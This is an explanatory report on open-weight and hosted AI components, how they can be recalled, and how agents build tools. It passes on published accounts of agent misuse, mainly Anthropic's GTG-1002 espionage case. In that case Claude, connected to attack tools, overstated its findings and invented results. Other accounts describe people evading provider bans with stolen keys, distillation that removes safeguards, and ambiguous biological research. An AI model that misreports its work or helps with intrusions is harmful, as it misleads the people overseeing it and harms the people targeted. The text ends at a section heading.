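# Open-source AI components, dual-use risk and access controls for AI agents

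## The parts of an AI agent, and which of them can be withdrawn

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model alone can only take in and produce text, but with tools it can search a database, edit a file, send an email or run a program. Most people who build agents use some components made by others. A component is any separately available part of an agent, such as a model, a code library, a tool, a dataset or an online service. Anyone, including people with harmful aims, can download many of these for free. AI companies, governments and the websites that distribute code have responded with access controls. How much a control can achieve depends first on who holds the component.

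The US standards agency, NIST, uses much the same definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. According to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), a model without tools suggests a list of steps that the user has to carry out one by one, and the model cannot see the results.

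### One agent, taken apart

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to plot how the capacity of a battery material falls with temperature, using measurements from forty published papers. The model reads the request and produces the next step, but it cannot open a paper by itself. It needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop.

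*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, divides the loop into four steps. The scaffold sends the model the task and the record of everything so far. It checks the reply for a request to use a tool. If it finds one, it runs the tool, in some configurations only after asking the user for permission. Then it adds the result to the record and starts again, until a reply marks the task as complete. The chemist's agent might search for papers on the first turn, open one on the second, and redraw a graph on the thirtieth to correct an axis.

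A tool is a function that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorts tools by their direct effect into perception, reasoning and action. Searching for papers is perception, analysing the numbers is reasoning, and saving the graph to disk is action. An agent's tools determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. The chemist's agent cannot order chemicals without a tool for ordering them, however capable the model is.

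Many tools are thin wrappers around libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for tasks such as extracting text from a PDF or drawing graphs. The papers themselves are held by an online service, in this case a publisher's database. The agent reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, often over the internet and with an account key. The key is a credential, like a password, and an agent often needs one to use a tool. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, gives login details to a browser tool, or gives access tokens to a tool that runs code. All of this also needs a computer, either the chemist's own or one rented from a cloud company.

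Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its central part is the MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools in a standard form. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a "host", the application that contains the scaffold, which can run several clients at once, each connected to one server. Calls are short. The sample call that the project published with the July 2026 version of the standard gives the action (call a tool), the tool (search), the search term (otters), and the name and version of the calling program (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Because both sides use the same format, the chemist can connect a stranger's paper-search tool to a scaffold that the stranger never saw. The project reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main development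 kits.

### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Robbes and colleagues say the model contributes more to a coding agent's performance than any other part. How the model is released also affects control more than how any other part is released.

A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through an account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so that they can run and modify the model themselves, whether or not its training data and code are public. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from an input.

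"Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The publisher must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data may stay private where the publisher cannot share it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier models called open source fall short of this definition, because their developers release neither the training pipeline nor the datasets. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models.

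The difference between open-weight and open-source matters much less for control than for reproducing a model, because the weights and some code to run them are enough to use a model and change it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses a scale that runs from systems for a company's internal use, through hosted access, to full release of weights, data and code, and draws its critical line where the weights become public. It lists five distinctive properties of models beyond that line: broader access, greater customisability, local running, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. These properties are hard to separate, since a laboratory that runs a model on its own machine can keep unpublished data away from any outside company, but for the same reason the model's developer cannot see what the laboratory does or stop it.

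The provider of a hosted model can still control it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model among the provider's options. Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer loses these options for that copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent and pass the result on, possibly without the developer's knowledge. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after people used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. A developer can't ban people who run downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because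 they don't need an account with the developer to use it.

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is not quite that sharp. Tse and colleagues add that even a hosting provider sees little of what its customers do downstream. It sees the chemist's requests, but not what the chemist does with the graph. Companies also host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware to run them. Such a company can close a customer's account, but the customer can still download the model.

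### Dual use

A component is dual-use if people can use it for both legitimate and harmful ends. An old example is the network scanner, which sends probes to the addresses on a network and lists which machines reply and what services they offer. An administrator can use it to find a forgotten server that needs an update, and an intruder can use it to find the same server. The program does the same thing in both cases. The two uses differ in who runs it and whether the network's owner agreed, which can't be determined from the code.

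Many parts of an agent have both legitimate and harmful uses. A tool that executes code can draw a chemist's graph, but Stein notes that attackers exploited general-purpose tools of that kind for cyber-espionage in 2025. A control that blocks the harmful use can also block the defence against it. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with advanced hosted models. CBS News reports that the safeguards on those models blocked the work as if it were an attempted attack, and that the company turned to open-weight models to help its investigation.

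### What a publisher can take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

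A provider can also cut off a single customer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding platform that connects its users to several companies' models, because it doubted that Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, would keep to its terms. It proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date and said it would provide no new models before then. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that OpenAI accounted for about 5% of the platform's user traffic. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it intended to add computing capacity for Claude on Cursor. When a provider withdraws a hosted model, whether the agent stops working depends on whether another supplier replaces it.

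Microsoft withdrew the code for a speech model it had released openly, but copies remained available elsewhere. It released the model, VibeVoice-TTS, on 25 August 2025 to turn text into long recordings of natural-sounding speech with up to four speakers. Eleven days later, according to the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), it removed the code because it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". The log's list of models also marks the speech generator's online trial as disabled. But other people had already copied the code, and AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror on Hugging Face, offers the model family with the missing code restored from one of those copies. Another Hugging Face page, also titled *VibeVoice*, still offered the withdrawn larger version of the model in August 2026, and its owner credits the user whose re-upload it duplicates. The page's description,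 carried over from the original, includes a promise to update the repository with mitigations if the team learns of undesired behaviour, which Microsoft cannot do in a repository that belongs to someone else. The site counted only three downloads of this copy in a month, so its survival shows that the model is still available but little about how many people use it.

Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it. A stricter licence gives the publisher a legal claim but may be of little practical help. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites their alleged military use as evidence that legal terms offer little security once the weights are public.

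Code is also hard to withdraw once it is released, even if its owner never meant to publish it. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a file that allowed readers to reconstruct the scaffold's source code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines. Trend Micro, a security company, describes the cause as a packaging error and reports that copies appeared in thousands of repositories within hours. Anthropic pulled the package and sent copyright notices, and GitHub, the code-hosting site, disabled more than 8,100 repositories, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. By then, according to *Inside Claude Code*, users had already made more than 40,000 copies. Copyright notices can remove public copies from a website, but they do not delete files from people's disks. The model itself stayed on Anthropic's servers, and anyone who wanted to run the leaked scaffold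 without a Claude account would have had to use a different model.

Libraries and tools follow the same rule, but two tools with the same name and function can differ in whether anyone can withdraw them, because they may run in different places. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, the server that provides a tool can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. If the chemist's paper-search tool runs locally, it will keep working after its author deletes the public page, as long as the database it searches is available. If it runs on the author's server, the author can switch it off.

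Remote and local tools also differ in how visible their use is. The operator of a remote tool receives every call. For local tools, the best public evidence is download counts. Stein used these to estimate usage but could not observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. Coding agents sometimes leave traces, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a change. Robbes and colleagues used these traces to estimate that at least 22% of the 128,018 GitHub projects they sampled had adopted coding agents. But users can turn the traces off in the settings, so the method works best for users who have no reason to hide that they use an agent.

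The table shows whether each part of an agent like the chemist's can be recalled. A part can be "recalled" if someone other than the user can stop it from working.

| Part | Who holds it | Can it be recalled? | Can its use be seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Yes. The provider can close an account, restore an earlier version or switch the model off | Yes, by the provider, but only the requests and replies |
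| Open-weight model | Everyone who has downloaded it | No. The developer can only stop distributing it | Not by the developer; a company that serves the model to others can see its own customers' requests |
| Scaffold that runs on the user's machine | Everyone who has a copy | No | Only through traces that the user can turn off |
| Library | Everyone who has installed it | No. The publisher can only remove it from the public registry | Downloads, but not use |
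| Local tool | The user | No, though a service that it depends on can refuse it | Downloads, but not use |
| Remote tool | The operator of the server | Yes | Yes, call by call |
| Online service, such as a database of papers | The service's operator | Yes. The operator can close the account or the service | Yes, but only the requests made to that service |
| Credential | The user, and the service that issued it | Yes. The issuer can cancel it | Yes, whenever someone presents it to the issuer |
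| Saved papers and datasets | Whoever saved them | No | No |
| The user's own computer | The user | No | Not by any publisher of the parts |
| Rented computer | The cloud company | Yes. The company can end the rental | In part: the company knows the account and how much computing it uses |

A user can build an agent entirely from parts marked "no" in the third column: an open-weight model, a free scaffold, local tools and saved data, all on the user's own computer. No publisher can switch it off. It may still be slow or weak, because the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has. Most tasks also eventually require something that isn't already on the disk, such as a database behind a login or a physical material that the user has to buy.

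## How an agent builds a new capability from free parts

Many of the forty papers the chemist's agent has collected show their measurements only as graphs. The agent can save the graphs as images, but none of its tools can turn the plotted points back into numbers. Free code for this exists in public repositories, the online folders where programmers publish their projects. But the programmers wrote it for people, and an agent can't call it until someone turns it into a tool. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems in which agents turn such code into tools themselves.

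### From a repository to a working tool

The agent first has to find suitable code. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) automated this search much as a programmer would do it. A model turns the user's request into up to five search topics, and the system retrieves 50 repositories from GitHub, mainly the most popular ones. The model then checks whether a candidate does what the task requires and includes the code, a list of the other packages it needs and setup instructions. The chemist's agent might find two projects that read graphs. One opens a window where a person clicks each point, and the other is a Python library with a function that takes an image and returns numbers. The library suits the agent better because the agent can call the function directly.

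Agents are better at finding relevant tools than at leaving out irrelevant ones. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a test in which the available tools change over time, an agent using GPT-5.5 retrieved 90% of the relevant tools, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant.

The agent must then install the library. A library for reading graphs needs other packages, such as ones for image processing, and often works only with particular versions of them. ToolMaker, a system presented in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), turns the code behind published papers into tools. It installs everything in a container, an isolated software environment that users can copy to other machines, and records each change as a command so that anyone can rebuild the environment. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), getting the code to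 run is more of a bottleneck in making new tools than writing it.

The agent then wraps the library as a tool by writing a short function with a name, a list of inputs (here an image and the range of each axis), an output (a table of numbers) and a description of when to use it. ToolRosella puts such functions in an MCP server. *Code2MCP* (2025) had already converted repositories this way and was tried on 50 of them. *Paper2Agent* (2025) extended the idea to a paper's data as well as its methods.

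The agent tests the tool by running it on an example. For the chemist, a good example would be a graph from a paper that also prints the numbers in a table, because the agent can compare the two. Often no such answer is available. ToolMaker's model gets one example input without the correct output, and has to judge from the result and any error messages whether the tool worked. If the graph reader gives a battery's operating temperature as 298 °C, the model can recognise that this is implausible and that the axis was probably in kelvin. It is much less likely to detect that the tool has swapped two curves of similar colour, because both sets of numbers look reasonable.

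If the test fails, the agent looks for the cause, rewrites the function and runs it again. ToolMaker restores the container to its freshly installed state before each attempt, because a failed attempt may have changed files, and gives the model a summary of its earlier attempts. One of its harder tasks was to make a tool that trains a classifier to predict a biological marker from microscope images of tissue. The model had to work out that the software must extract numerical features from the images before training the classifier on those features. ToolMaker took nine rounds of correction and 33 actions, which cost $2.27, and the finished tool passed all its tests.

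Finally, the agent can save the tool, so the chemist's next project starts with a working graph reader. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026) describes an agent that saves whole sequences of tools. After a task succeeds, a model writes a short description of the sequence that leaves out the specific numbers and substances, which makes the sequence easier to apply to other cases.

The evidence that saved tools help is weak so far. *CUAWright* (2026) gave an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol a workspace for its own code during computer tasks. The agent saved at least one file of code in 85% of the tasks, but it ran only 192 of the 776 files more than once. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents doing office work, Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools on one benchmark and used 12 of them again in later tasks. Agents that used their own saved tools did not score detectably better than agents with only a command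 line, but the command-line agents could also write fresh code whenever they needed it, so the result doesn't show that writing code was useless. In *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent with an improved set of reusable functions fully solved 23 of 108 tasks, compared with 21 with the original set. Saving tools seems mostly to spare the agent some repeated work, and to add less than the ability to make them.

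### How often the conversion works

Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker on 15 tasks, most of them medical. They checked the results with 124 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output. The tests used inputs that ToolMaker had not seen, and a tool counted as correct only if it passed all its tests. ToolMaker, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, made correct tools for 12 of the 15 tasks (80%), at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. OpenHands, a general coding agent, made correct tools for 3 tasks with the same model. In almost half the tasks, OpenHands's installation script crashed, so the tool never ran.

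One of ToolMaker's three failures came from an incomplete example. The tool it built had to predict from a protein's sequence which parts of the protein touch each other. The tool passed 13 of its 15 tests but failed on a sequence with a masked position, which the example input lacked. When the researchers added a mask to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed all the tests. The chemist's graph reader could fail in the same way if the agent tested it only on graphs with a single curve.

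The 80% figure is probably too high for repositories in general, because Wölflein and colleagues chose only ones they had managed to install themselves. Di and colleagues tried a broader set of 122 repositories from 35 fields, and counted a conversion as successful if it produced at least three working tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex converted 8% of them when asked to write everything in a single pass. ToolRosella converted 34% on its first pass and 61.5% after three rounds of repair. Human engineers who used the same Codex model as an assistant converted 90%, but they took about 32 minutes per repository, compared with about 7 for ToolRosella.

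Of the 81 repositories that failed on the first pass, 61 failed because of missing packages or other problems with the software environment. The repair rounds fixed 34 of the 81. Some of the rest depended on downloads that no longer worked or on settings that the repository didn't mention, and an agent can't fix those by rewriting code. Others, like the graph reader with the clickable window, had no functions for an agent to call. The engineers succeeded with 90%, so most of the repositories that ToolRosella failed on were still usable by someone with more skill or patience. ToolRosella also handles only Python code, which leaves out a lot of scientific software.

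An agent can also write a tool from scratch. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of what a set of tools should do, without code or documentation. The models wrote the tools either in a single attempt or in a loop of up to ten steps, in which they could run and correct their code. A small model then tried to solve tasks with the finished tools, so that differences in the results came from the tools. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of tool servers that started and responded rose from 14% in a single attempt to 98% with the loop, and the task success rate rose from 10% to 58%. These figures are from the paper's main table; its text gives different values for some results. The share of Gemini's tools that passed strict tests, including unusual and invalid inputs, rose only from 4% to 26%. The loop helped far more with crashes than with subtler mistakes, presumably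 because a crash produces an error message and a wrong number usually doesn't.

### The supply of ready-made tools

An agent doesn't have to convert anything if someone has already published the right tool. To measure the supply of such tools, Stein searched for MCP servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a registry for them, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no user had starred, then used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were not really servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, compared with about 4,900 tools in January 2025.

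The same model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action. To check the results, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. With one of these, the chemist's agent could use a publisher's website even if nobody had written a tool for that publisher.

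Agents also help write the tools. Stein looked for traces of coding agents, such as their configuration files, in each server's first month. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share may be higher, since some agents leave no traces. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it had even one trace, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work the agent did.

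The figures for action tools count downloads, not calls, and only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data. Servers that run remotely don't need to be downloaded. Stein also counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so each download of a server with twenty action tools adds twenty to the total, even if an agent calls only one of them. The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence of what developers installed, but weaker evidence of what agents did.

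The number of tools is also a poor measure of their quality. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), which tests agents on computer tasks, found that existing servers mostly offered simple tools that often duplicated one another. Its developers picked 192 existing tools by hand and had a model write 72 more. Public counts would miss tools that agents write for themselves and never publish. Stein, who proposes tool counts as an early signal for regulators, expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building tools whenever they need them.

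### Why the whole can do more than the parts

No single part of the chemist's agent could produce the plot of battery capacity against temperature. The publisher's database holds the papers but can't identify which graphs matter. The graph reader turns points into numbers but can't identify what they measure. The model can use a caption to work out that a curve shows capacity at −10 °C, but it needs the other parts to supply the paper and the numbers. The scaffold combines these abilities by passing each part's output to the next. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), a free library of 33 engineering capabilities for agents, divides the work the same way, with the model planning and explaining, tested code doing the calculations, and each result coming back with a check.

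To measure how much their tools contribute, Di and colleagues added them to three other agent systems, which they otherwise left unchanged. The average success rate on scientific tasks rose from 16% to 82% in one system, from 22% to 82% in another and from 1% to 78% in the third. Such large gains are plausible because many of the tasks needed specialised software that the agents otherwise had to get working by themselves. But these agents could not have made all of the tools, since human engineers had to finish converting the 47 repositories that ToolRosella could not handle. A language model judged most of the answers, and people reviewed only the unclear cases.

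In one case study, an agent combined tools for reading papers, generating candidate materials and simulating their performance to find a solar-cell material that contains less lead. It proposed a mixture of tin and lead with a predicted efficiency of 16–19%. A laboratory test measured 17%, which was within the predicted range but below the 20% the researchers wanted. This is only one case, and the agent's proposal still had to be tested in a laboratory.

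Written instructions can also improve an agent without any change to the model. Developers publish them as "skills", packages of guidance, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. A skill for the chemist's agent might explain the different ways studies define a battery's capacity and how to convert between them. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared 18 combinations of models and scaffolds on 87 tasks, with and without skills. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the success rate by 16.6 percentage points on average. The gain ranged from 4 to 26 points across combinations, and on some tasks skills could partly make up for a model's smaller size.

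Agents have so far been worse at writing skills than at using them. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports that in an earlier edition of the same benchmark, skills written by the models lowered the success rate by 1.3 points. Even the curated skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The worst drop, 39 points, came on a task the model already did well, where the skill contained conflicting advice. The average gain from curated skills therefore seems to come from human expertise that the model lacked.

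Much of this expertise is free. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a public library of research procedures that had almost 38,000 stars on GitHub at the end of August 2026. The paper was written by employees of K-Dense, the company that maintains the library. They estimate that about 36,000 computers copied it in two weeks, but note that this is not a count of people or uses. Agents can also make better use of published papers in a different format. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes packages that contain a study's code, full specifications, raw results and failed attempts. Agents that worked from these packages reproduced results 64% of the time, compared with 57% without them. This modest gain came from reorganising information about existing research.

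### How errors add up over a long task

An agent can have suitable tools and still fail at a large project. *ResearchClawBench* (June 2026) gave agents 40 complete research tasks from 10 sciences and scored how much of a published paper's findings they recovered. The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5, which *ResearchClawBench* describes as far from reliable. The agents often used the wrong experimental procedure, produced evidence that didn't match the published paper's, or missed that paper's central scientific point. Models released since then may do better.

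One reason is that small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose the chemist's task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the plot. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a correct plot is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%.

Checking the work can help as much as a better model. If the agent notices every mistake and retries the step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. The table also shows the results when checking or retrying works less well.

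| Success at first attempt, per step | What happens after a mistake | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Nothing | 36% |
| 99% | Nothing | 82% |
| 95% | The agent notices every mistake and retries once, with a 95% chance of success | 95% |
| 95% | The agent notices half of its mistakes and retries those once, with a 95% chance of success | 59% |
| 95% | The agent notices every mistake, but a retry works only 23% of the time | 46% |

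The 23% in the last row is roughly the share of failed repositories that ToolRosella fixed in its first round of repair. Converting a whole repository is harder than a typical step in a task, so the row is only an illustration, but it shows why the assumption that attempts are independent matters. ToolRosella succeeded with 34% of repositories on its first pass. If every later attempt had the same chance of success, the first repair round would have added 22 percentage points, and three rounds would have brought the total to 81%. The first round actually added 15.6 points and the total reached 61.5%, even though the system could use error messages from earlier attempts. Some causes of failure, such as a package that is missing from the internet, persist from one attempt to the next.

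Mistakes at different steps can also depend on each other. Xia and colleagues found that small flaws in a tool's design grew into much larger losses by the time another model used the tool. If the graph reader mislabels an axis, every later calculation will be wrong, however carefully the agent does it.

Dependence can also make the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose the publisher's database is down for 5% of the chemist's tasks, so every step in those tasks fails, while every step in the other 95% succeeds. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but 95% of the tasks succeed instead of the 36% that the simple calculation predicts. Retrying immediately doesn't help, because the database is still down. To predict how an agent will do on a long task, an evaluator therefore needs to know the average success rate per step, whether failures cluster in certain tasks, how many failures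 the agent notices and how often a second attempt works.

### Testing the model and testing the system

These results matter for safety tests because developers often test a model by itself to find out what people could do with it. Such a test can misrank models that people will use in agents. In Xia and colleagues' single-attempt test, GPT-4.1 had a task success rate of 33% and Claude Haiku 3.5 only 1%. When both worked as agents that could run and correct their code, Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 47% and GPT-4.1 43%.

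Combining models raises a similar problem. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) concluded in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time is not enough to judge how people could misuse them.

A better test covers the whole system: the model, its scaffold, its tools, the number of attempts it gets and the way it checks its work. The whole system can score lower than the model alone, as it did on the 16 tasks where skills lowered performance. But testers can't try every system that someone might build. The tools in Stein's collection alone form almost 16 billion possible pairs. Most would be pointless, but nobody knows in advance which few are useful.

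The available parts also change after a model is tested. A model that can't finish a task at release may be able to a year later with a better scaffold or a newly published tool. If a later test gives a worrying result, the developer can still restrict a hosted model, but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

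## Recorded misuse of agents built on free tools

Records of actual misuse are a second source of evidence, because testers can't try every system that people might assemble from public parts. Most of the detailed public records concern cyberattacks and come from Anthropic and Google, which sell AI models and investigate how attackers use them.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported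 AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The attackers built their agent much as the chemist might, using MCP servers to connect Claude to ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The code they wrote themselves mainly connected these parts rather than adding new methods of attack. One instance of Claude divided the work among others, and the software kept records so that an operation could continue over several days.

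People chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and approved which data to take. Claude did most of the work between these decisions, including writing exploit code, testing stolen credentials and sorting stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

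Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Exaggerated discoveries are harder to catch than false credentials, which fail at login, because the person checking has to know what was already public.

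The security tools and the MCP standard were free. The scarce resources were access to a capable model, which Anthropic could cut off, and people who could build the framework, choose targets and check the findings.

### What outsiders could check

Sceptics mainly objected that Anthropic published no technical indicators, which are traces of an attack such as the internet addresses the attacker used or the fingerprints of its files. Security companies often publish these so that other organisations can search their systems for the same attacker. Without these indicators, outsiders couldn't confirm that the attacks happened as Anthropic described or check whether China was behind them. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, who might have confirmed parts of its account.

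The figure of 80–90% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from the speed, number and pattern of requests, but didn't define a unit of work. In its two examples, the human operators account for between about 1% and 14% of the combined working time. Claude's share would probably be even larger if measured by requests, since the agents sent several a second at busy times, but it would be much smaller if measured by important decisions, since people made most of those. None of these measures shows how much Claude added, because scanners and password crackers already automate a lot of work and Anthropic had no comparison with a similar team using the same tools without a model.

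Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The company also has a commercial interest, since its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence. But it also disclosed that spies had used its product, and it reported Claude's failures as well as its successes.

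MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, later added the campaign to it. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* sorts the attackers' actions into standard categories, which helps defenders compare this case with others. It attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus", a more cautious wording than Anthropic's. The entry contains no technical indicators and cites the same source for every technique. Its details closely match Anthropic's account, so it is better read as a classification of that account than as independent confirmation.

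### How the method spread in 2026

Anthropic's broader review, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic counts it as misuse when companies do it covertly and without permission. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found only one case, of distillation, that involved its more capable Fable or Mythos models.

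The main change since 2025 was that a wider range of attackers used this kind of agent. Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, used the method it had described in the GTG-1002 case. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but some later attackers downloaded public ones that already connect a model to attack tools.

One French-speaking activist used such a framework in spring 2026 against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 target organisations, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including records of people's political opinions. The framework was free, but access to Claude was restricted, and the activist ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys whose owners paid for the usage.

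Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic takes cases like these as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The students are not a clear example, because one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. The activist is a better example, but Anthropic does not establish how skilled the activist was beforehand. The students' group also depended on Claude, which was harder to obtain than ordinary reverse-engineering software.

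More autonomous attacks were not always more harmful, and several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. None of the cyberattacks depended on an entirely new technique. According to Anthropic, the main change was lower cost, because agents did work that had previously required teams of people.

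Cases outside cyberattacks show a similar division of work. One operator used Claude with browser tools to compare prices and find suppliers for Russian government and defence customers, though the individual requests looked like ordinary purchasing. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for a network of some 70 false news sites. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little attention.

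Some distillation could eventually put a hosted model's abilities into open-weight models. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says the Chinese company used such exchanges to help train its Qwen models. According to Anthropic, Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model trained this way.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic found it hardest to judge people's intentions in five biological cases. In May 2026, one of its classifiers (programs that screen requests for dangerous content) blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research concerned changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily or better evade the immune system. Such work could help develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application described the work as civilian, but it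 was to take place at a military institute.

The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The platform could also use another company's model, so Claude was not its customers' only option.

A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan studies of how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers restricted this work to the company's weakest class of models, which it estimates gave mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but understanding that gene better could also help someone preserve or strengthen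 its effect.

The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. One built a collection of venom molecules that could be used to develop painkillers or paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe them only vaguely in progress reports, which could conceal a weapons programme or protect unpublished work.

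Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In the venom and toxin cases, it banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could do without determining the purpose of the research. It concludes that classifiers alone cannot reliably distinguish legitimate from hostile research of this kind, and that providers also need to verify who their users are. In a separate review of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

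These cases do not show that Claude helped anyone make a biological weapon. They also provide little evidence about agents built on free tools, because Claude mainly helped with planning, analysis and writing. The scientific literature was easier to get than laboratories and live viruses, which were scarce. The orthopoxvirus application described access to high-security laboratories, and the bird-flu group probably already had samples of the virus.

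### Evidence from victims and attackers' servers

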